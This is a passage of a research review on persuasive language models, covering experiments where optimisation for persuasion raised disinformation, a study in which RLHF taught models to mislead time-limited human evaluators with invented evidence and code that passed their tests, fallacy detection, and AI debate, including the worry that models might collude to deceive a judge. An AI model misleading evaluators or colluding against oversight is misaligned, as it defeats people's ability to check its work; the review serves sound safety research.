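Later experiments rewarded models for winning a competition. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. Each model wrote competing messages about the same product, candidate or story. GPT-4o mini then simulated twenty people with different personalities, who compared the messages and explained their preferences. El and Zou trained each model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, which they called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

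El and Zou found that models trained with text feedback beat their untrained versions in 50.5% to 57.5% of comparisons, depending on the model and the task. When they tested Llama's sales pitches on people, participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases.

GPT-4o checked each message for misconduct. The table shows the percentage of messages it flagged before and after training with text feedback.

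| Task and type of misconduct | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.91 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.60 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.70 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.69 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.97 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.66 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 5.53 |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.37 |

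Misconduct increased in nine of the ten pairs, although El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. The increases varied a lot in size. Disinformation from Qwen nearly tripled, from about 17 posts to 49 in a test set of 1,024. Misrepresentation in its sales pitches rose by 40%, but that amounts to about four more pitches.

It is also unclear whether the misconduct persuaded the audience. Qwen misrepresented products more often after training, yet its pitches won only 50.5% of comparisons, barely more than chance. Llama's posts became more popular while containing less disinformation. The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look clearer than it was by pairing a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation. The tables show that the 4.9% gain was Llama's, while the 22.3% increase came from Qwen, which gained only 2.4 points when trained the same way.

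El and Zou's examples show how much these categories differ from the discussion rules. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, a detail missing from the product description. Another reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the figure in the news story was at least 78. Like the lies in the Nigeria letters, these unsupported claims don't in themselves break a rule, and customers in this experiment couldn't ask for a defence.

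The campaign statements are more likely to contain derailed moves. An untrained model described a candidate as a "powerful defender of our Constitution", while the trained versions had the candidate opposing "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". The second phrase may break the standpoint rule by attributing to opponents an aim they don't have, and the starting point rule by treating the assault as an accepted fact. To decide, an analyst would need to know what the opponents had proposed and what the intended voters already believed. GPT-4o was checking for populism, which a candidate can use with or without breaking a rule.

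### Listeners who are also language models

Cheng and You trained Llama-3.2-3B to argue for claims taken from debate websites and similar collections. They rewarded it for single messages in training but also tested it over three rounds, which is closer to a discussion. The listener, another model, Llama-3.1-8B, chose one of seven positions from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The average gain over three rounds rose from 0.21 points before training to 0.38 afterwards. Gains also rose with two other listeners not used in training, so the model had probably learned more than the quirks of one listener.

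But the choice of listener mattered much more than the training. Without any training, the same model moved one of the other listeners, Mistral-7B, by 1.34 points. A developer who trained against Mistral would reward arguments that might do little to persuade Llama, and perhaps even less to persuade Ben.

Cheng and You studied how selectively models disclose information by measuring the similarity between a model's messages. They found that larger models repeated themselves less as a conversation went on. This is a weak measure of selectivity, because a chatbot could make a new point in every message and still never mention the vouchers. Their main results also don't include the accuracy of the arguments, so the gains from training could have come from better evidence, more careful omissions, falsehoods or fallacies.

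In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) give another reason for caution about simulated listeners. They asked a language model to read conversations and score how human the listener seemed, from 0 to 100. Real people averaged 80, and an ordinary language model playing a listener averaged about 65. A simulated listener that tracked its beliefs in an explicit network and updated them after each message averaged 81.

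Because the judge was itself a language model, these scores are only modest evidence about people. The simulated listeners also responded differently from each other, which matters more. A naive persuader shifted the ordinary model's belief slightly in the intended direction, but shifted the belief of the listener with the belief network slightly the other way. Changing the listener also changed the ranking of the persuaders. Training on simulated audiences can therefore show that pressure to persuade changes a model's arguments, but which changes appear may depend on the weaknesses of the audience used.

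### More facts, and more false ones

The largest experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 19 language models discuss politics with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a model that argued for a set position, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared participants' final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

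The models received one of eight instructions. Telling them to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by an average of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling them to appeal to the listener's moral values, or to draw out the listener's views before arguing, worked less well than that basic instruction. Giving them information about the individual listener added less than half a point on average. This suggests that these models gained little by tailoring their arguments, though the average could hide a small group of vulnerable listeners like the one in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

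Hackenburg and colleagues also tried two kinds of training. In the first, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. In the second, they trained a separate reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change the listener's mind. The persuading model then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the reward model selected the one it scored highest.

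GPT-4o extracted 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations, and a version with web search rated their accuracy. On a sample of messages, its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of all the claims accurate. The next table shows how several changes affected persuasion and accuracy, both in percentage points.

| Change | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
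|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with the reward model (Llama models) | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.26, not significant | +4.89 |
| Using GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Telling Llama-3.1-405B to use fabricated information | −0.73, not significant | −2.51 |

The reward model provides the most direct evidence about optimising for persuasion, and it reduced accuracy fairly little. Accuracy changed much more between the two versions of GPT-4o, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it modified the model, so nobody outside the company can attribute the change to training for persuasion. Instructions also affected accuracy. When told to concentrate on facts, the March 2025 version made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under the other instructions.

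Hackenburg and colleagues found little sign that the falsehoods themselves persuaded people. Telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive, although this test is weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only two and a half percentage points. Across their experiments, conditions with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Both results suggest that persuasiveness depended on the number of claims and that the false ones were a by-product, perhaps because a model that has to keep producing facts runs out of accurate ones.

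In the most persuasive conditions, the models moved opinions by 15.9 points and made 22.1 claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. Across all conditions, they averaged 5.6 claims per conversation, 16% of them inaccurate. These figures imply about 15 true claims and 7 false ones in a highly persuasive conversation, compared with about 5 true claims and 1 false one in an average conversation.

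This by-product affects the drift argument, whose weakest premise is that some derailed moves persuade better than sound ones. If inaccurate claims can become more common without being more persuasive, derailed moves might too, as long as training favours something that tends to produce them. For example, a chatbot that gives Ben twenty reasons instead of five may include more false analogies because it has run out of good comparisons. If the bad arguments contribute little to the persuasion, though, a developer could remove them without making the chatbot much less persuasive.

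Fact-checking can't show whether the models used more bad arguments. Suppose the chatbot tells Ben that takings rose by a tenth after a seaside resort closed its main street. If the figure is correct, a fact-checker would count this as an accurate claim, even if the resort is so different from Ben's town that the comparison breaks the argument scheme rule.

On the other hand, a protagonist is supposed to give reasons. O'Keefe had already found in his reviews that speakers who spell out their supporting arguments persuade slightly better. If most of the additional claims were true and relevant, listeners in the more persuasive conversations had more reasons to evaluate, though also more claims to check.

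### How the models beat champion debaters

In later experiments, models competed against people with strong reasons to win. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with ordinary people, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win £1,000. Listeners weren't told whether their partner was a person or a model. The researchers instructed the models to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had worked best in 2025, but did not train them for persuasion.

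The models were more persuasive than every group. The researchers then invited 43 debaters back and gave them a tool to practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their old conversations. The researchers also tested models that had to write about as fast and as much as the debaters.

| Persuader | Average words per reply | Average seconds per reply | Persuasive effect compared with unrestricted AI |
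|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | −4.1 points |
| AI restricted to human speed and length | 55 | 92 | −4.2 points |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | less than 1 | – |

The restriction removed the models' whole advantage over the coached debaters and reduced the number of checkable claims from about 37 to about 12 per conversation. Listeners rated the restricted models lower on the strength of their arguments and on how much the listeners had learned. Ratings for enjoyment and feeling understood fell about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

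The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by 54%, or about 1.6 per conversation, from roughly three to between four and five. The restricted models made about 12 and were no more persuasive. The debaters may have chosen better claims or connected them better to what the listener had said. The restriction changed length, speed and number of claims together, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of any one.

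Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible reasons why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add some support, a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular listener, or listeners might take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. The first two are compatible with a reasonable discussion, provided the claims are relevant and the model answers questions about them. The third is more troubling, because the listener would be persuaded by an impression of strength without weighing the reasons.

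The unrestricted models made 37 claims in conversations of about six and a half exchanges, or nearly six claims per exchange. The researchers suggest this may have left people less opportunity to think critically and answer back. Opinions that people adopt without much thought tend not to last, so the researchers would then have expected the models' effect to fade faster than that of human persuaders. It didn't when they contacted participants again five to ten months later. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. This is some evidence against the idea that the models outperformed human persuaders only by overwhelming people, though both effects had become small.

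Listeners were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether the listener thought the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones. If the same were true of derailed moves, a reward for changing people's minds would barely penalise them.

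However, some derailed moves are easier to spot than a false statistic. Someone in a 14-minute chat about housing policy has little chance to check a figure, but Ben can remember what he conceded, or reread the chat, and see that the chatbot has misreported it. Other breaches, such as a false analogy between two towns, may be as hard for him to detect as a false figure.

In a further experiment, which measured behaviour, participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The model, which had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, raised about 15 pence more per person than the canvassers. Participants also rated it higher for leading them from one commitment to the next, but the ratings don't show whether it argued soundly from what people already accepted or exaggerated their concessions.

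### Counting techniques

Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) classified the persuasive techniques that models use, including when nobody asks for persuasion. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, they simulated 6,000 conversations between five models and users who replied in different styles. The opening questions came from Reddit posts that discussed mental health, marketing or politics, or asked for simple explanations. A language model labelled the techniques in the models' replies, using a list of 40.

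All but three of the models' 7,657 replies contained at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63.4% of popular human answers to the same Reddit posts. Threats appeared only in the human answers. The definition of a technique is broad. It includes encouragement and evidence, and the most common technique, "logical appeal", appeared in 68.9% of the models' replies. By this definition, Anna uses a persuasive technique whenever she gives a reason. Poungpeth and colleagues also note that a message containing a technique isn't necessarily persuasive.

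When the models were told to be persuasive, logical appeals rose to 77.4% of replies, and framing rose by 18 percentage points from about a third. Techniques that encourage users to reflect fell by nearly 18 points, to 3.7%. Users therefore got less help in finding the doubts that a critical discussion relies on them to raise. This isn't evidence of derailment, because the discussion rules don't require an arguer to invite the other party to think again.

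Moore and colleagues compared rhetorical style with changes in people's beliefs. GPT-5 argued with participants, who reported their belief after every message, and another model rated each message for logic, emotion and appeals to authority or credibility. In 32 conversations, greater use of appeals to authority or credibility was associated with slightly less persuasion. The association was in the same direction in 750 conversations from an earlier experiment, and neither set showed a clear effect of logic or emotion. The persuading model chose when to use these appeals, so it may have used them more often with listeners who were already resisting.

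Even if appeals to authority persuade people less, we still wouldn't know which appeals training would favour, because citing Dr Meijer on street closures and citing an astrologer would both be labelled appeals to authority. The labels for framing and emotion also cover both sound and derailed moves.

### Has anyone counted broken rules?

None of these experiments classified the arguments by the ten discussion rules, and no published study appears to have compared breaches of those rules before and after optimising a model for persuasion. Two studies from 2026 come close.

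*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) uses a formal dialogue game devised by the logician Henry Prakken. A program records each party's commitments, as in Hamblin's games. It also enforces the rules for taking turns and ending the discussion, and works out which side has won logically. The study ranked 22 participants by logical success and, separately, by how persuasive they seemed in 9,702 comparisons. The two rankings differed systematically, which supports the distinction between arguing well and seeming to argue well. Because the program enforces the rules, the study doesn't show how often models break them when they are free to. It also compares different participants, not the same model before and after training for persuasion.

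*Truth or Sophistry?* (2026) measures the soundness of models' arguments. When models had to defend false answers to factual questions, only 24.6% of DeepSeek-V3's arguments and 9.0% of GPT-4's were logically sound. Both models did considerably better on debatable topics. This fits the expectation that models will use more fallacies when there is little to say for the side they must defend. But the study counts both fabricated evidence and faulty reasoning as failures of logic, so the figures combine false claims with bad arguments. The models were also under pressure from the position they were assigned, not from training for persuasion, which might have raised or lowered these percentages.

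The central prediction of the drift argument therefore remains untested. Optimisation for persuasion increased false claims in several experiments, with at least one clear exception in Llama's social media posts. Models also leave things out when they argue for one side, but these experiments did not measure whether optimisation made the models' true claims more selective. To measure that, researchers would need to list the relevant facts available to the model, including the unfavourable ones, and check which it mentioned.

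To test for derailment, researchers would need whole conversations from the same model before and after training, and coders who didn't know which were which. The coders would have to identify the rule and the soundness condition behind each verdict. The researchers should report breaches both per conversation and per argument, because a model that makes four times as many arguments may commit more fallacies in total even if each argument is as good as before.

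Suitable material is hard to get. Hackenburg and colleagues have published only 24 example conversations from their experiments with experts. The UK AI Security Institute, which supported the research, doesn't allow them to share the rest, partly because others could use conversations labelled with their persuasive effect to train more persuasive models. El and Zou have released their simulations, so other researchers could generate new messages and classify them. But the customer in these simulations can't answer the sales pitch, and so can't ask for a defence or have a concession misreported. Researchers would therefore learn little from the messages about the burden-of-proof, starting point or closure rules. Cheng and You's three-round discussions would be better material for studying those rules.

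## Can evaluators detect derailed moves in machine-written argument?

Training can discourage derailed moves only if an evaluator, a person or another model, recognises them. Researchers have mostly tested human evaluators on the simpler task of judging whether a model's answer is correct.

### Checking answers against the clock

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots. Developers collect people's judgements of a model's answers, train a reward model to imitate those judgements, and then train the original model to score well on the reward model. Wen and colleagues didn't instruct their models to mislead anyone.

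In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers who had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run it on their own tests. The last two columns cover only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

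| Task and reward | Evaluators' errors before | Evaluators' errors after | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of this task | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

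After training, the models were hardly more accurate, but evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their answers. A coin toss would be wrong half the time, so the evaluators in the first row did worse than chance on the trained model's answers. The evaluators hadn't become careless, since the readers used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's work.

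The reading model already invented evidence before training, but some of it was nonsensical, and the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, its invented evidence was more convincing and its arguments more consistent. It also quoted the passage selectively, and its causal fallacies became harder to spot. The programming model wrote more tangled code that passed the evaluators' own tests and contained fewer of the mistakes that people look for first.

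This is what the drift argument predicts, since the obvious faults became rarer and the subtle ones survived. But Wen and colleagues drew these observations from examples and evaluators' comments, and didn't count fallacies. The evaluators also judged only the answers, so they could reject a wrong answer because of something in the passage and never notice the causal fallacy in the argument for it.

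The models were small even for 2024, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current systems, but the explanation for them will probably hold for longer. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead of evaluators' approval, the model misled people far less often, which suggests that rewarding approval caused the problem. They also tried a detector based on a model's internal activity. This kind of detector had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF model.

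### Judging without the answer

Evaluators might learn from experience which models to distrust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using questions about science, logic and probability. Participants answered the questions, discussed five of them with an assistant for up to five minutes each, and then revised their answers. The assistant consistently argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others.

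Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation learned to tell the assistants apart, following the helpful one 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the unhelpful assistant persuaded people 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%, but Jones and colleagues conclude that the two were equally persuasive. They also found that arguing for the truth made an assistant more persuasive only when participants were already confident of their own answer.

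This is discouraging for disputes like the one about the high street, where nobody may ever find out whether closure helped trade. But many breaches of the discussion rules are easier to give feedback on. If a chatbot claims that Ben conceded something, a trainer can show the evaluator the transcript straight away. Jones and colleagues didn't test whether such feedback would work.

Asking a model to explain its answers may make its errors harder to detect. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) found that explanations made people who could not check a model's answers more likely to accept them, whether or not they were correct. Only explanations that gave arguments both for and against an answer helped people tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

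People who can't check an argument have to judge it by other features. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. A model trained to persuade can easily produce all three, and the most persuasive models in the political experiments wrote long replies full of factual claims.

An author's name or label can also influence the verdict. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) gave 505 Americans a short introduction to fallacies and asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as a slippery slope or a hasty generalisation. People had written all the comments with AI help, but the researchers told some participants that the author was human, others that it was an AI or a mixture of the two, and a fifth group nothing. Three language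 models rated the same comments.

| Who rated the comments | No fallacy | Fallacy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, no label | about 3.8 | 2.40 | about 1.4 |
| People, label "written by AI" | about 3.8 | 2.53 | about 1.3 |
| People, label "written by human" | about 3.8 | 3.35 | about 0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.59 | 2.35 | 1.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.38 | 2.68 | 0.70 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.85 | 2.19 | 0.66 |

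With the human label, people penalized fallacies only about a third as much as they did with no label, while the models' ratings hardly changed with the label. Nahar and colleagues describe the models as generally stricter than people, but stricter ratings don't necessarily separate sound arguments from fallacious ones. Claude gave low ratings to both kinds of comment, and people who saw no label separated the two more widely than any model did. Rating gaps are only a rough guide to detection, since people and models may use a five-point scale differently.

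These results suggest that people are fairly good at spotting plain textbook fallacies after a short lesson, provided that nothing encourages them to trust the author. Disguised fallacies are harder to spot, as the Amsterdam ratings of threats and insults showed. Readers would also be less likely to spot a chatbot's fallacy if someone pasted it into a letter under his own name, because they would think a human had written it.

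Models may resist labels and still be unreliable judges. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) found that rhetoric can sway them. In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies*, Labruna, Modzelewski and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two messages was more persuasive, and the models tended to choose whichever came second, regardless of its content.

### How a fallacy classifier works

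A classifier is a program that sorts text into categories. To build one for fallacies, researchers list types of fallacy, with definitions and examples. Annotators mark the passages that fit each type. The researchers train a model on some of the marked text, run it on the rest, and compare its labels with the annotators'.

Accuracy would be a misleading score because most types of fallacy are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sentences from a chatbot contain a straw man. A program that never flags anything would be 95% accurate without finding any of the 50. Researchers therefore use precision, the share of flagged sentences that contain the fallacy, and recall, the share of the fallacies that the program finds. If a program flags 40 sentences and 20 of them contain a straw man, its precision is 20/40, or 0.5, and its recall is 20/50, or 0.4.

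The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here it is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. A perfect program scores 1, and one that finds nothing scores 0. When there are many types of fallacy, a "macro" average gives each type equal weight, while a "micro" average pools all the decisions, so the common types dominate.

*A Corpus of Persuasion Techniques in Slavic Languages* (Piskorski, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2026) contains 222 documents from Bulgarian and Polish parliamentary debates and Russian Telegram posts, with 7,412 marked passages. Its 25 techniques include familiar fallacies, such as the straw man, but also slogans, repetition and emotionally loaded language, which needn't break any discussion rule. About half of the sentences contain at least one technique.

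Two native speakers annotated each document, met to discuss unclear cases, and passed their work to a curator for correction. Piskorski and colleagues explain why some techniques were especially difficult to identify. A change of subject can feel relevant in a complicated debate. Annotators have to remember what the other side said and notice a slight distortion to recognise a straw man. A false equivalence may look fair to anyone who doesn't know the subject well.

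Suppose Ben complains about losing parking spaces, and a chatbot replies that the town is getting a new bus route. One annotator may call this a red herring, while another thinks the buses answer his complaint. Which of them is right depends on why Ben needs to park, since a bus won't help him if he delivers furniture. A curator still has to choose one label, and a classifier that gives the other is marked wrong when its F1 score is calculated. Some of the errors counted against a classifier may therefore be cases on which careful people would disagree.

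Piskorski and colleagues trained a separate language model for each language and tested it on sentences left out of its training data. The table shows some of the F1 scores, with the number of test sentences containing the technique in brackets.

| Technique | Bulgarian | Polish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 0.42 (37) | 0.59 (44) | 0.17 (63) |
| Appeal to authority | 0 (6) | 0.61 (12) | 0 (4) |
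| Straw man | 0.29 (10) | 0 (6) | 0 (10) |
| Whataboutism | 0.17 (8) | 0 (3) | 0 (5) |
| Macro average, all 25 techniques | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

With so few examples, one or two more correct answers could change a score a lot. Still, the models did best on techniques that are common or have a recognisable vocabulary, and poorly on those that depend on what somebody else said. The same pattern appeared when five general-purpose language models, without special training, sorted sentences into six broad groups of techniques. F1 scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.56 for attacks on reputation, but only from 0.08 to 0.28 for distraction, which includes the straw man and whataboutism.

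Piskorski and colleagues present these figures as baselines, and the general-purpose models were older or smaller than today's leading ones. Earlier results on English were also modest. *DeflectBench* (Kanke, 2026) cites F1 scores below 0.55 for trained classifiers on 13 types of fallacy in 2022, and below 0.15 for strong language models on 23 finer types in 2023.

A better score on such a list still wouldn't measure reasonableness. One of the six groups, "justification", covers statements supported by an explanation or appeal, including an appeal to authority. An evaluator that penalised every appeal to authority would also penalise a chatbot that correctly cited Dr Meijer on street closures. Labruna and colleagues had models score messages on the same six groups, and the scores improved predictions of which of two arguments had changed a Reddit user's mind. A developer could use such scores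 to make a chatbot more persuasive just as easily as to make it more reasonable.

### Fallacies on request

Machine-written arguments sometimes name the fallacies they use, which should make those fallacies easier to detect. Kanke asked four leading models to deflect 80 claims, ranging from plain facts to falsehoods, by attacking the speaker, bringing up somebody else's wrongdoing (whataboutism) or changing the subject (a red herring). Two smaller models then judged the 23,990 responses.

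| Model | Refused | Produced a fallacy and named it | Produced a fallacy without naming it or adding a serious disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.3% | 51.2% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 33.0% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.3% | 19.3% | 79.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.1% | 31.4% | 68.9% |

Whether a model refused depended far more on the wording of the request than on the claim. Average refusal rates for the 80 claims ranged only from 19% to 30%, whereas a change of wording could move a single model's rate by nearly 100 percentage points. These figures measure how often the models comply with a request, so they don't show how often the models derail a discussion when nobody asks them to. A name in the response is a weak safeguard, because a user can delete it before sending the argument to someone else.

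Kanke's two judges agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 for personal attacks, 0.84 for whataboutism and 0.68 for red herrings. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance. For example, if two judges each independently call 90% of remarks harmless, they will agree on about 82% of them by chance. If they actually agree on 91%, that is halfway from 82% to 100%, so kappa is 0.5.

But about a third of the responses named the fallacy, which gave the judges the answer. Kanke also had no human labels to check the judges' answers against, and warns that two judges can agree and both be wrong. The lower figure for red herrings fits the Slavic annotators' difficulty in judging changes of subject.

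In some responses, Claude pointed out that the claim it was supposed to deflect wasn't a criticism, so whataboutism didn't apply. A reply that brings up another country's misconduct can deflect a charge only if somebody has made one, and an evaluator can't tell from the reply alone whether anybody has.

### The same sentence with different verdicts

Suppose the council's chatbot writes to Ben, "You haven't shown that closing the street would hurt trade." Whether this is a reasonable move or a derailed one depends on what happened earlier in the exchange and on how the chatbot uses it.

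| The discussion | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Ben has claimed that closure would ruin the shops, but has given no reasons. | Sound, because Ben put forward a standpoint and has to defend it when asked. |
| Ben has only asked what evidence there is that closure would help. | Breach of the burden-of-proof rule, because the chatbot is demanding a defence from someone who merely expressed doubt. |
| Ben has tried to defend his claim and failed, and the chatbot concludes that closure would do no harm. | Breach of the closure rule, because a failed defence of one standpoint doesn't prove the opposite. |
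| The council has approved the closure, and Ben is appealing under a procedure that requires him to prove harm. | Sound in that setting, if the procedure gives him a fair chance to do so. |

Ben's commitments differ between the first two discussions. In the third, the chatbot uses the sentence in the concluding stage to settle the dispute, though it could reasonably have used the sentence earlier as a criticism. The fourth has its own soundness conditions, which come from the appeal procedure and may not appear anywhere in the conversation.

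A classifier that reads one sentence at a time receives identical words in all four cases, so it has to give them the same label. If a test contained the first two discussions in equal numbers, the classifier would be right exactly half the time, regardless of its size or how much data it was trained on. If it flagged every sentence, it would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and a respectable F1 of 0.67, without distinguishing any sound requests from derailed ones.

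Developers can give an evaluator the whole conversation and a description of the setting. The evaluator then has to work out what each party has committed itself to, including what they concede indirectly or try to avoid saying.

### Following evasive answers in court

Cross-examination is a demanding test of the ability to detect derailed moves, because a witness has to answer a lawyer who wants to discredit the testimony. Zheng, Li and Beaver (2026), in *Strategic Dialogue Assessment*, collected 3,325 questions and answers from three American trials, including those of O.J. Simpson and the Enron executives. Three annotators judged about 800 turns from this material.

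In one exchange, a prosecutor asked an expert on police coercion how many courts had refused to accept him as an expert. The expert replied that one court had rejected a line of testimony that his own would have laid the foundation for, and began to explain that the issue was a particular theory. His explanation limits the damage that the admission does to his side.

Annotators judged whether each answer committed the witness to something that helped his side (1 point), was neutral (0.5) or harmed his side (−1), or whether it failed to address the question (−0.5). They also marked answers that were irrelevant, unclear, implausible or inconsistent with earlier ones. Zheng and colleagues combined these judgements into a benefit and a penalty for each turn, and a running balance of the two. Answering indirectly reduces both the gain from a helpful statement and the damage from a harmful one.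 A witness who contradicts himself loses benefits gained earlier. Zheng and colleagues admit that the point values are somewhat arbitrary.

They compared how well people agreed with one another and how well 12 language models agreed with people. The first four rows of the table give kappa, and the others give rank correlations, where 1 means that two judges put the answers in the same order.

| Judgement | People with one another | Models with people, average |
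|---|---|---|
| What the answer commits the witness to | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Relevance | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Clarity | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Truthfulness | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Benefit of the turn | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Penalty of the turn | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| Running balance | 0.83 | 0.27 |

The models seem to judge relevance, clarity and truthfulness as well as people do, but faults of these kinds were rare, so a judge could score well by seldom reporting any. On commitments, the models agreed with people only slightly more than they would by chance. Larger models did better. Versions trained to reason at length before answering were mostly no better, and were worse at recognising penalties.

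The models' written reasoning shows some of what went wrong, although it may not reflect how they reached their verdicts. For the expert's admission, one model's reasoning alternated between "harmful" and "helpful" before settling on "helpful" because he was controlling the damage. It treated a well-handled concession as no concession at all. Another model's reasoning identified a question as an attempt to undermine the witness, but then counted his "yes" in his favour.

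A good score on this test wouldn't show that a model can judge derailment, because the scores measure how an answer helps or hurts the witness, not whether it is reasonable. In the Enron trial, a defence lawyer put a long accusation to the company's former finance chief and asked whether that was what he was suggesting. He replied, "Are you asking me?" Zheng and colleagues count this reply as a failure to commit, and note that such a delay may help a witness later. An analyst judging the reply by the standards of a critical discussion would ask whether he was avoiding a defence he owed or checking what the question was.

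Even so, an evaluator that can't tell what Ben conceded is unlikely to notice when a chatbot derails the argument by exaggerating the concession. People aren't a perfect standard either, since the three annotators often disagreed about who was winning an exchange (kappa 0.29).

None of the models in this test, which included GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B, was among the strongest now available, so newer ones may do better. Training might also help. In *PRAGREST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare what a speaker said with what the speaker could have said instead. One fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, came within a percentage point of estimated human performance on three tests of implied meaning. Those tests mostly involve ordinary speakers who want to be understood, whereas a witness under cross-examination may want a concession to go unnoticed.

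## Does an opponent or a set of critical questions expose derailed moves?

An evaluator who reads only one side's argument has to find its faults alone. In a critical discussion, the antagonist looks for those faults. If a chatbot falsely tells Ben, "You've already agreed that the trial was a success", a second model could quote the message in which he said only that the trial was fair evidence. The evaluator would then only need to check one message instead of a whole conversation.

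Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 that AI developers use opponents in roughly this way. In AI debate, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides which is right. Irving and colleagues expected this to favour the truth because they thought lying convincingly was harder than refuting a lie.

### Arguing to convince a judge

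A debate adds a third party to the two in a critical discussion. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser describe the same change in adjudication, where the parties try to convince the adjudicator instead of each other. The adjudicator ends the dispute, so neither party has to change its mind.

This removes much of the reason to concede. If Ben asks about the weather on the ten Saturdays and Anna answers well, he can say so and lose nothing, because he wants to know whether the closure would work. A model rewarded when the judge rejects Anna's case does better by moving on to another objection. It also gains from false accusations, such as claiming that Anna invented a concession when she had quoted Ben exactly. The opponent therefore has the same incentive to derail as a speaker trained to persuade.

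Courts limit this with special rules, most of which van Eemeren and Houtlosser regard as specific versions of the discussion rules. Debates between models have had far fewer rules, mainly limits on the number and length of turns. These debates also depend on the models really opposing each other, and *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) warns that advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

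### Debates before human judges

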